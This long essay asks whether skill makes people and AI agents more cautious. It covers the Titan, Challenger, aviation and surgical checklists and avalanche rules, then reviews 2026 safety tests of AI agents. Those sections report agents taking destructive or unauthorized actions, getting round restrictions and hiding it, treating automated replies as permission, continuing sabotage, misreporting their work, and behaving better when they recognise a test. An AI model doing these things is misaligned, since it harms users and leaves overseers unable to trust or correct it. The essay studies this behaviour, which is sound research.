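The *Titan*, a submersible run by the American company OceanGate, imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*. All five people on board died, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The *Titan*'s hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for a deep-diving passenger vessel, and no independent body had certified the submersible.

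In reports published in August and October 2025 respectively, the US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both attached great importance to a dive in July 2022. People heard a loud bang as the *Titan* came up, and hull sensors gave different readings on later dives. OceanGate attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame and carried on diving. The NTSB concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had separated, and that the company had misread its monitoring data and so failed to take a damaged vessel out of service.

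By then, the *Titan* had reached the wreck several times, and it did so about a dozen times in total before the accident. Twelve safe dives are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 22% per dive. That limit holds only if the risk stays constant, but a hull that weakens under repeated pressure becomes more dangerous with each successful dive.

Financial pressure seems to have reduced safety at OceanGate, as in Rasmussen's model. The company left the *Titan* outdoors in Newfoundland over the following winter, and a former engineering director told the Coast Guard's hearing that it was short of money and had compromised on safety. But normalization of deviance explains only part of the case. Vaughan's engineers slowly relaxed a standard they had started with, whereas Rush had rejected outside certification from early on. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine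 operations after he criticised the safety of the hull. The Coast Guard also found that the company had used intimidation to avoid scrutiny, which gradual acceptance of risk does not easily explain.

### Hindsight and the hot stove

Because investigators know the outcome, they can find ignored warnings before almost any accident. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people think the outcome of a historical episode was more predictable if they have been told what it was. If 80% of engineering projects tolerate some known fault, and these faults don't affect safety, 80% of accidents will still happen on projects that tolerated one. To show that drift is dangerous, researchers have to compare projects that had accidents with projects that didn't.

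NASA had many other worries at the time, and the official who approved the 1983 waiver told the Commission that the boosters had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Feynman also found that standards had slipped for the engines, which had not caused an accident. NASA had originally adopted the US aviation regulator's rule for certifying engines, which counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After cracks appeared, NASA counted only a broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. This suggests that drift was common at NASA, but also that it often did no harm.

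The link with cold weather was also less obvious than it now looks. The Commission compared flights only by damage to the field joints, the type that failed. If we also count damage to the joints at the boosters' nozzles, 10 of the 19 warmer flights had damaged rings, and the probability that all four of the coldest flights would have damage by chance rises to about 1 in 9.

Still, hindsight can't explain all of the evidence, because some of it predates the accident. Six months before the launch, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that if a field joint failed in the same way as the nozzle joint, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". A few weeks later, in August 1985, Thiokol named the field joints as the greatest potential risk. However, nobody has counted how many equally alarming memos concerned parts that never failed.

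Experience can also make people too cautious. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one. People who have a bad result early tend to avoid the activity, so they never collect the evidence that would correct their view of it. People who start with good luck keep going, and may later find out that they were wrong.

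Suppose 1,000 people take up a sport in which each outing carries a 1-in-50 chance of a painful but survivable accident, and everyone who has an accident quits. After ten outings, about 183 people have quit and 817 have never been hurt. Those who quit had one accident in at most ten outings, so judging by their own records, the sport looks at least five times as dangerous as it is. To the others it looks perfectly safe, and all of the future veterans will come from this group.

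## Checklists and crew training imposed on reluctant experts

People learn little about rare dangers from a long run without accidents, so airlines and hospitals impose caution through checklists and rules about how crews work together instead of leaving it to each expert's judgment. If skill alone made people careful enough, these measures should add little.

The aviation checklist dates from an expert's mistake. On 30 October 1935, Ployer Hill, who headed flight testing at the US Army's Wright Field, took off in the prototype of a new Boeing bomber with the gust lock on, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked so that wind can't damage them. The bomber climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed, killing Hill and Boeing's test pilot. Army pilots then drew up short lists of things to check at each stage of a flight. The lists were a form of caution rather than skill,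 because they took a little time on every flight to guard against a lapse of memory and didn't make anyone a better pilot.

### Captains who did not act on warnings

A checklist is little help when a captain makes a bad decision and nobody stops him. On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain, one of his airline's most senior 747 instructors, had begun his take-off without clearance while a Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. His first officer had stopped him moments earlier by pointing out that they had no clearance. During the take-off run, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was out of the way. The captain said firmly that it was, and carried on.

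On 28 December 1978, a captain with over 27,000 flight hours kept United Airlines Flight 173 circling near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while his crew dealt with a landing-gear fault and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times but never insisted on landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

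In both cases, somebody on the flight deck had the information that could have prevented the crash. We can write the value of a second person as

**share of the captain's errors caught = n × s × h**

where n is the chance that a junior notices the error, s the chance that they speak up clearly, and h the chance that the captain acts on it. Suppose n is 0.9 while s and h are both 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) The crew then catches 22.5% of the captain's errors. A junior skilled enough to notice everything would raise this only to 25%, but if s and h rose to 0.9, the crew would catch 73%.

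### Crew resource management

At a 1979 NASA workshop for airlines, researchers reported that many accidents came from failures of communication, leadership and decision-making rather than poor handling of the aircraft. United began the first full training programme in 1981. This training, now called crew resource management (CRM), is meant to raise s and h. Captains learn to brief the crew and invite challenges. Juniors practise stating a concern, proposing an action and insisting if the captain ignores them. Crews also learn to divide the work so that somebody keeps flying the aircraft and watching the fuel while others deal with a fault.

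Some captains disliked crew resource management (CRM) training. The psychologist Robert Helmreich, who evaluated CRM for many years, reported with his colleagues that pilots dismissed the early courses as "charm school", and that a minority left with worse attitudes than they had before. The pilots had a point, because the early courses relied on personality questionnaires and games that had little to do with flying. Later courses used realistic flights in a simulator, and from 1998 US airlines had to give their pilots CRM training.

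There is stronger evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training changes how crews behave than that it reduces crashes. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that courses generally improved attitudes and often changed behaviour in the simulator or cockpit. Their 2006 review of 28 further evaluations, some from outside aviation, found that trainees liked the courses but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed. Neither review could establish whether CRM had made flying safer.

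Airline crashes are too rare to settle whether crew training prevents them. If training halved the crash rate, a difference of two standard errors would require about 24 expected crashes among untrained crews and 12 among trained ones. If untrained crews had one fatal crash per million flights, each group would have to make 24 million flights. Airline accident rates have fallen a great deal since the 1970s, but engines, navigation and ground-warning systems improved over the same period.

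Surgery allows a better test than aviation because deaths are more common. In 2010, Julia Neily and colleagues reported on team training in American veterans' hospitals, modelled on crew resource management (CRM). Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that received the training and by 7% in 34 that had not. The study did not assign hospitals at random, but it is still better evidence that such training saves lives than anything from aviation.

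### Checklists in hospitals

In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on 103 intensive-care units, nearly all in Michigan, that had tried to prevent infections from central venous catheters (tubes placed in a large vein). Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters that were no longer needed. A nurse could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Within 18 months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. But when English hospitals ran a similar programme, infections also fell in units that had not yet joined it, so some of the Michigan improvement might have happened anyway.

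The World Health Organization's surgical checklist covers much more, with 19 items that the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include confirming who the patient is and which part of the body to operate on, giving antibiotics in time, counting sponges, and having everyone introduce themselves by name and role.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half. Health authorities adopted the checklist quickly, and Ontario made hospitals publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months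 after they introduced it, and found no significant change in deaths or complications. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, then found a large drop in complications in a Norwegian trial.

| | Operations before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
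| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

(The second Norwegian death rate covers only patients whose teams completed the whole checklist.)

These results conflict less on deaths than they seem to. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, which rules out a halving of the odds but not a useful benefit. If the observed drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The fall in deaths in Norway could easily be due to chance, and so could the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, which are the fairest comparison with Ontario.

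The disagreement over complications is harder to explain. Urbach and colleagues identified complications from administrative records, which they admit capture them less well than direct monitoring does. About 61% of their patients also went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-country study, so many of their patients had little to gain from a checklist.

### Using a checklist and ticking its boxes

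Defenders of the checklist argued that Ontario's surgical teams had not really used it. Ontario hospitals reported completing it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 on. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, describes an editorial in which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures. The province had required public reporting but no team training. A nurse could tick every box while the surgeon carried on preparing, and the hospital would still report full compliance.

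At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Compared with patients treated before its introduction, the odds of death were 77% lower where the team completed it and 57% higher where the team didn't use it. Skipping a checklist shouldn't make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed, so teams probably skipped it more often in the riskiest cases, such as emergencies. That would exaggerate the benefit of completing it.

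Critics could reply that the early results were implausibly good. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the room, but the staff knew about the checklist programme either way.

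The results at individual hospitals also leave the cause unclear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, teams completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, yet complications dropped from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain the drop, since the six steps didn't include the checklist's introductions and briefings. Staff might also have performed better because they knew they were being observed (the Hawthorne effect).

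Team training doesn't guarantee better results either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a study of an American programme that combined the checklist with team training, coaching and monitoring. Deaths and overall wound infections hardly changed, though infections after bowel surgery halved.

In the Norwegian trial, Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties one at a time, in random order. They could then use the specialties still waiting to check whether complications were falling anyway, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do. After allowing for any such trend, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist.

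This is the best evidence that the checklist works, but it is weaker than you would expect from the number of operations. Only five units took part in the random draw, and the analysis treated patients as independent although those in one specialty share surgeons and routines. Complications also fell in the 820 operations where teams did not complete the checklist, from 19.9% before to a rate that the published percentages imply was about 15%. Partial use may have helped, or something else may have improved.

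Taken together, these studies are more consistent with a moderate benefit from actually using the checklist than with a halving of deaths or no effect. The added caution would also take little time, since the Norwegian operations took no longer than before. The surgeons in these trials were already fully trained, so any benefit came from precautions that their skill had not led them to take.

### The Bedford crash

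Experts can also stop following a rule long after their profession has accepted it. On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on, as the Boeing bomber had 79 years earlier. It ran off the runway into a ravine and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. One pilot had over 11,000 flight hours and the other over 18,000, according to Aerossurance's *Gulfstream G-IV Take Off Accident & Human Factors (N121JM)*. They had flown together for about 12 years.

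Moving the controls through their full range before take-off takes seconds and would have shown that the lock was still engaged. NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that the crew had failed to complete this check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. The check matters only when someone has also forgotten to release the lock, so leaving it incomplete had no consequences on those flights and became normal.

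The lock should also have kept the throttles from moving more than 6 degrees, but in tests on nine other G-IVs they moved three to four times as far. When the engines didn't reach the expected power, the captain engaged the automatic throttle instead of stopping. He then found that he couldn't move the controls and said that the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had acted within about 11 seconds, but they took about 10 seconds to brake and another four to reduce power. The NTSB also blamed Gulfstream for the faulty design and the FAA for certifying it.

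The NTSB asked the business-aviation industry to find out how often crews failed to complete flight-control checks before takeoff. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed recorded data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did an incomplete check before 15.6% of flights and no check before 2.0%, so the Bedford crew were extreme but not alone in skipping checks.

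The true rates may be higher, because only 1% of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and those that did were probably among the more careful. The data also don't include the pilots' experience, so we can't tell whether veterans skipped the check more often than newer pilots.

News of the crash had little lasting effect. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.8% before the accident and 1.5% after the preliminary report, but had risen to 2.0% by the end of 2015. The accident may not explain all of the initial fall, because the highest rate, 6.3%, came in January 2013, the first month of data. Incomplete checks did not become significantly less common. In the last three months of 2015, after the final report, crews failed to do a full check before 17.6% of flights, almost exactly the earlier average.

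### Skiers with nobody to enforce a rule

Airline pilots have employers and regulators, but a recreational skier can ignore any procedure without penalty. Avalanche experts have nevertheless designed many. The Swiss mountain guide Werner Munter, for example, reduced the decision to a calculation:

**risk = danger ÷ (product of the precautions)**

The danger score is 2, 4, 8 or 16, doubling with each step in the avalanche forecast from low to high. Each precaution also has a value, such as 4 for staying on slopes under 35 degrees and 2 for keeping the group small. A party divides the danger score by the product of its precaution values and should go only if the result is 1 or less. On a day of considerable danger (8), a small group on a 33-degree slope gets 8 ÷ (4 × 2) = 1 and may go. If the forecast is high (16), the same group gets 2 and should stay off the slope.

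Unlike most safety checks, this rule can require people to give up the activity. It also requires more caution as conditions worsen, whatever the skier's ability. But a skier who dislikes the result can ignore it.

McCammon's *Beyond decision making* (2025) lists 13 avalanche decision aids, including one of Munter's, the Canadian *Avaluator* and several checklists and apps. He concludes that researchers have seldom evaluated whether such aids work, that the methods don't last, and that nobody studies their failures. He also points out that recreationists won't follow safety policies and that nobody can fine them for breaking the rules, so instructors can offer only knowledge and skills.

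These aids may fall out of use not only because nobody enforces them, but also because simple rules forbid many slopes that turn out to be safe, and experienced skiers may believe they can tell which ones. Without records of how often people follow each method and what happens when they don't, nobody can say whether experts are wrong to abandon it.

### Making a rule hold

Enforcing a step requires someone to observe whether people carry it out. Ontario's published compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves. In Michigan, a nurse watched the doctor insert the catheter. The Bedford jet's recorder held evidence from 175 take-offs, but investigators examined it only after the crash. The NTSB recommended that one pilot read out each checklist item and the other verify it and respond, so that both would immediately notice an omission.

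People also have to be able to report mistakes without ruining their careers. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation that removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to this system within ten days, which gives pilots a reason to reveal errors that no inspector would have found. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, so a crew that habitually skipped a check would have less reason to come forward. Monitoring flight data, with the names removed, can reveal such habits even if no one reports them.

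Juniors need the authority to stop the task as well as permission to raise concerns. The flight engineers at Tenerife and Portland did speak up, but the captains still made the decisions. The Michigan nurses could stop the procedure themselves, so they depended less on the doctor's willingness to listen. Nobody has tested how much this authority contributed, because the programme introduced it together with the checklist, training and regular feedback on infection rates. This authority also helps only if the junior notices a problem. At Bedford, the two pilots had both skipped the same check for so long that neither was likely to challenge the other.

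## What tests of AI agents show about capability and caution

Researchers can compare AI agents more directly than climbers. They can give an older and a newer model (the trained system that runs an agent) the same task hundreds of times and count how often each does something harmful or unauthorized. Because the researchers assign the task, one model can't distort the result by choosing harder tasks than the other.

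Tests published in 2026 had conflicting results. In most of the developers' own tests, more capable models did less harm than their predecessors. But a British government institute found that one of the year's most capable models did more harm than its predecessors.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, finished Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 but gave it only to selected partners because it was so good at hacking. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a safety test in which the agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. The agent is short of time and can't reach a human for guidance. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up without properly looking for a safe solution.

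Mythos Preview did something destructive in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. Both rates were lower than those of the earlier Claude models tested, including its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The second rate matters because an agent could avoid all damage by refusing to do anything.

Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let both models continue. Mythos Preview was again less destructive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Harmful high-stakes actions that nobody had asked for were also much rarer, and deception-related behaviour fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6.

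These averages do not rule out rare reckless acts. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single job, it also shut down similar jobs belonging to other users, despite warnings to be careful. Others got around restrictions to finish difficult tasks, and in a few cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that they were trying to complete their assigned tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

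Even those earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic still thinks that Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest risk of this kind of any model it has released, and compares it to an expert mountain guide who leads clients into more dangerous places. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is a judgment that takes into account the model's greater ability and freedom as well as its behaviour on tests.

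### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a later hacking test, Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how often the two models misbehaved:

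| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Caused a harmful or unauthorized outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

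OpenAI built the tests with the barrier and the automatic reviewer after Astra finished training, so it can't have trained the model on them.

The planted-target test comes closest to measuring caution as a willingness to give something up. OpenAI picked hacking problems so hard that Astra solved only 1.3% of them, and planted another answer of the kind Astra was seeking in a place that was easier to reach but off limits. Astra left that place alone, and so accepted failure in almost every run. The office tasks are less informative about caution because each could be completed safely, and a more skilled agent may just have been better at finding the safe route.

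Rules on when to stop and ask the user also reduced Sol's rate of bad outcomes in office work by 10.8 percentage points, about 70% of the improvement from replacing Sol with Astra.

OpenAI then simulated both models doing more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 such flags for Astra and 73 for the other model, but also an increase in flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords.

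### Tests in which misbehaviour rose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the same two models and got the opposite result. AISI reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify what was in scope.

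Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission shows little caution if the agent then goes ahead without a real answer.

Some of the increase may come from skill, because AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. GPT-5.5 completed none, but that doesn't show it would have held back if it had been able to succeed. Skill can't easily explain why the results for Astra and Sol point in opposite directions, though, since Astra left OpenAI's planted target alone even though it was skilled enough to attack it. The two tests offered different temptations, and restraint in one situation evidently doesn't guarantee restraint in another.

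Other comparisons also show misbehaviour increasing. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, though both did so rarely. In another test, outside evaluators gave models the record of a session in which an agent had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. However, Mythos Preview never began such sabotage unprompted in these tests.

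OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication. The model had also become less likely to slack off on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorized actions. Without published rates, it is unclear how much less reliable the model was, but OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to give up a release.

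### Tests with little change

OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of misbehaviour, according to the passages of its system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve.

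Cheating on AISI's hacking exercises also shows no clear trend. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the rates were 9.1% and 7.8%. If each model had about 475 runs, the differences between models from the same company could easily be due to chance.

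### Why the rates can't be pooled

The rates of misbehaviour in these tests depend so much on how researchers designed each test that averaging them would not give a general rate. OpenAI's test of barriers begins just after the agent has met one, and mostly involves low stakes. Sol's 64% and Mythos Preview's 0.3% therefore don't mean that Sol was 200 times as reckless.

Safeguards and the clarity of instructions also vary. AISI switched off the filters on Astra to see what the model itself would do, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often customers would see such attacks. After a security incident, AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. Nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and according to OpenAI, AISI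 considers this a possible contributing cause. The two models also come from different companies, so differences in training may explain the gap better than differences in capability.

Most of the favourable results come from developers, who choose which tests to run and which to advertise. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra left out the independent findings of simulated attacks, while reporting that Sol had gone beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never had. OpenAI did include the independent findings in the system card.

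A test can also miss the situations in which serious failures occur. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* objects to broad claims about a model's alignment (how well it acts as its developers intend) based on tests of everyday tasks. Anthropic's experience offers some support for this objection. Its automated tests had not revealed how serious the reckless acts could be, because the tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which those acts occurred.

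Models may recognize a test and behave better in it, and this is the hardest problem to correct for. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, examines runs in which OpenAI's models reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored. In one test, about 7% of such runs by each of Sol and Astra contained reasoning about faking good behaviour. In the other tests, Astra's share was higher than Sol's.

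Better test recognition could produce a large apparent improvement in a model's behavior. In an invented example, a model breaks a rule in 20% of runs when it doesn't recognize a test and in none when it does. If it recognizes 30% of tests, its measured rate of rule-breaking is 14%. If its successor recognizes 80% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 4%, although the rate in ordinary use is the same. Test recognition can't explain AISI's result, however, unless it made Astra behave worse. That is possible, since an agent might attack more freely if it treats the targets as unreal, and AISI calls recognition of the simulation the main limitation of its results.

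### Fewer failures per task, but more tasks

Even an accurate fall in the failure rate doesn't establish proportionate caution, because the tests hold the number and difficulty of tasks constant. In this invented example, the failure rate falls tenfold while the number of tasks grows a hundredfold:

| | Tasks per year | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
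| Newer model | 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

The newer model fails one-tenth as often per task but causes ten times as many failures in total, because it does 100 times as many tasks. If users also trusted it with more important work, so that each failure did three times the harm, total expected harm would be 30 times that of the older model. To keep total failures at the older model's 100, the newer model's failure rate would have to fall to 1 in a million tasks.

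In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags per task than Sol, so it would reach Sol's total if it did a little over twice as many tasks. The test can't show whether this happened, because that depends on how much people use each model.

### Whether models can predict their own success

An agent that could tell in advance which tasks it would fail could decline them or ask for help. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether models can do this by asking them to estimate their chance of succeeding at a task. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones, though Claude models did improve.

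On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. When models could learn from earlier failures, some became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to accept, but others did not.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the bad ones came mainly from overestimating their chances of success rather than from a high tolerance for risk. Predicting their own success more accurately could therefore make them more careful without changing that tolerance, as with the climbers who would have stayed home if they had known the true odds.

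Barkan and colleagues' study predates Mythos Preview and Astra, so it can't show whether the most capable models of 2026 predict their success any better. OpenAI's newer tests measure whether an agent reports accurately on work it has already done. Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, and was ten times as likely to fail to mention that its search tool was unavailable. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about. None of OpenAI's tests has the agent estimate its chance of success before it starts work, when it could still turn the task down.

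## Whether the human evidence carries over to AI agents

Tests of AI agents mostly hold the task constant, so they can't show what happens when operators give more capable agents harder and more important work. There is plenty of evidence about what happens when more skilled people take on such work, but AI agents differ from climbers and pilots in ways that could make them either more or less careful.

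An optimist might expect capability by itself to prevent the worst accidents:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes great competence.
2. Great competence includes foreseeing harmful side effects.
3. An agent that foresees harmful side effects will avoid them.
4. So an agent capable of causing a catastrophe will not cause one by accident.

"By accident" has to cover any catastrophe that the developers and users did not intend. If it covered only harm that the agent failed to foresee, the conclusion would not rule out a catastrophe that the agent foresaw and caused anyway.

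### Whether a catastrophe takes competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Acting at random, the agent might cause small problems, but even writing a change that the engineers accepted would take considerable skill, so they attribute catastrophe to competence.

That protection depends on the engineers checking the changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system with fairly limited ability can have large effects if people deploy it widely or give it a critical job. A forum post, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that moderately capable AI could do catastrophic harm if governments and companies respond badly enough. In one of its examples, a director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her email and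 had to run to her computer to stop it deleting her messages. The agent needed access to do this but very little skill, though losing some email is far from catastrophic.

The human record is only weak evidence on whether growing competence brings growing caution. The people whose decisions led to the Tenerife collision and the loss of *Challenger* were highly skilled, but airlines and NASA don't give such jobs to beginners. A beginner flying a 747 would be more likely than an experienced pilot to crash it.

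### Whether competence includes foresight

Here the human evidence moderately supports a weak version of the premise. Veterans have fewer accidents than newcomers in roughly the same job, presumably in part because they know where the dangers are. But experts miss dangers too, especially on hard tasks. If Sharaf is right about Castle Peak, four trained guides didn't recognise that they were in an avalanche path.

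AI agents have also done harm that they may not have foreseen. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, says agents that deleted databases or caused an infrastructure outage may have misread instructions or failed to predict the consequences of their actions. It found no conclusive evidence of scheming in these more severe cases.

Optimists can reply that current agents are not competent enough for the argument to apply to them. A commenter on the post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects mistakes to almost disappear at some extreme level of intelligence, because an AI could then accurately simulate the world, from atoms up through molecules, cells and people, and test its plans before acting. In reply to a different commenter, the post's author argues that theoretical knowledge mostly comes from trying things, so an AI that does something radically new will have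 no existing knowledge to rely on.

The author's argument seems right as long as agents work at the limit of their abilities. Accurate simulation would raise that limit, but operators could then assign harder tasks. No one can yet test whether mistakes eventually vanish, because the claim concerns systems far more capable than today's.

### Whether foresight leads to avoidance

The human evidence counts most strongly against the premise that an agent will avoid harm it foresees. People often recognise a danger and accept it. Trained avalanche victims had gone onto slopes with at least as many signs of danger as the slopes untrained victims had gone onto, and *Challenger*'s managers launched after years of discussing damaged O-rings. However, these people had human reasons for carrying on, such as reaching a summit or keeping to a schedule, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about AI.

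Some direct evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found representations of rule-breaking, security risk and concealment, even when its written reasoning didn't clearly show them. An earlier version accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It then worked on the question independently and reasoned that its final answer must not be too accurate.

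An agent can therefore continue an action it represents as forbidden. Representing an action as forbidden isn't quite the same as foreseeing serious harm, and Anthropic chose these cases because the model had misbehaved. But the premise is that foresight is enough to produce avoidance, and a few clear exceptions make that doubtful.

Foresight could still make some agents cautious. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* suggests that if an AI knows it is capable of self-destructive actions that people don't understand, it may become reluctant to do some of what they ask. That would be caution in the strict sense, because the agent would give up the task. The agent would also have to place enough value on avoiding the harm, which the premise takes for granted.

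### The mountain guide

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but thinks it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it has released. To explain how both can be true, Anthropic compares a seasoned mountain guide with a careless novice. The seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than the novice, because seasoned guides get hired for harder climbs and can take clients to more dangerous and remote places.

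The accident formula from the first section shows how this can happen, here with invented numbers:

| | Trips per year | Chance of a fatal accident per trip | Deaths per accident | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy climbs | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Seasoned guide, easy climbs | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Seasoned guide, hard climbs | 50 | 1 in 500 | 2 | 0.2 |

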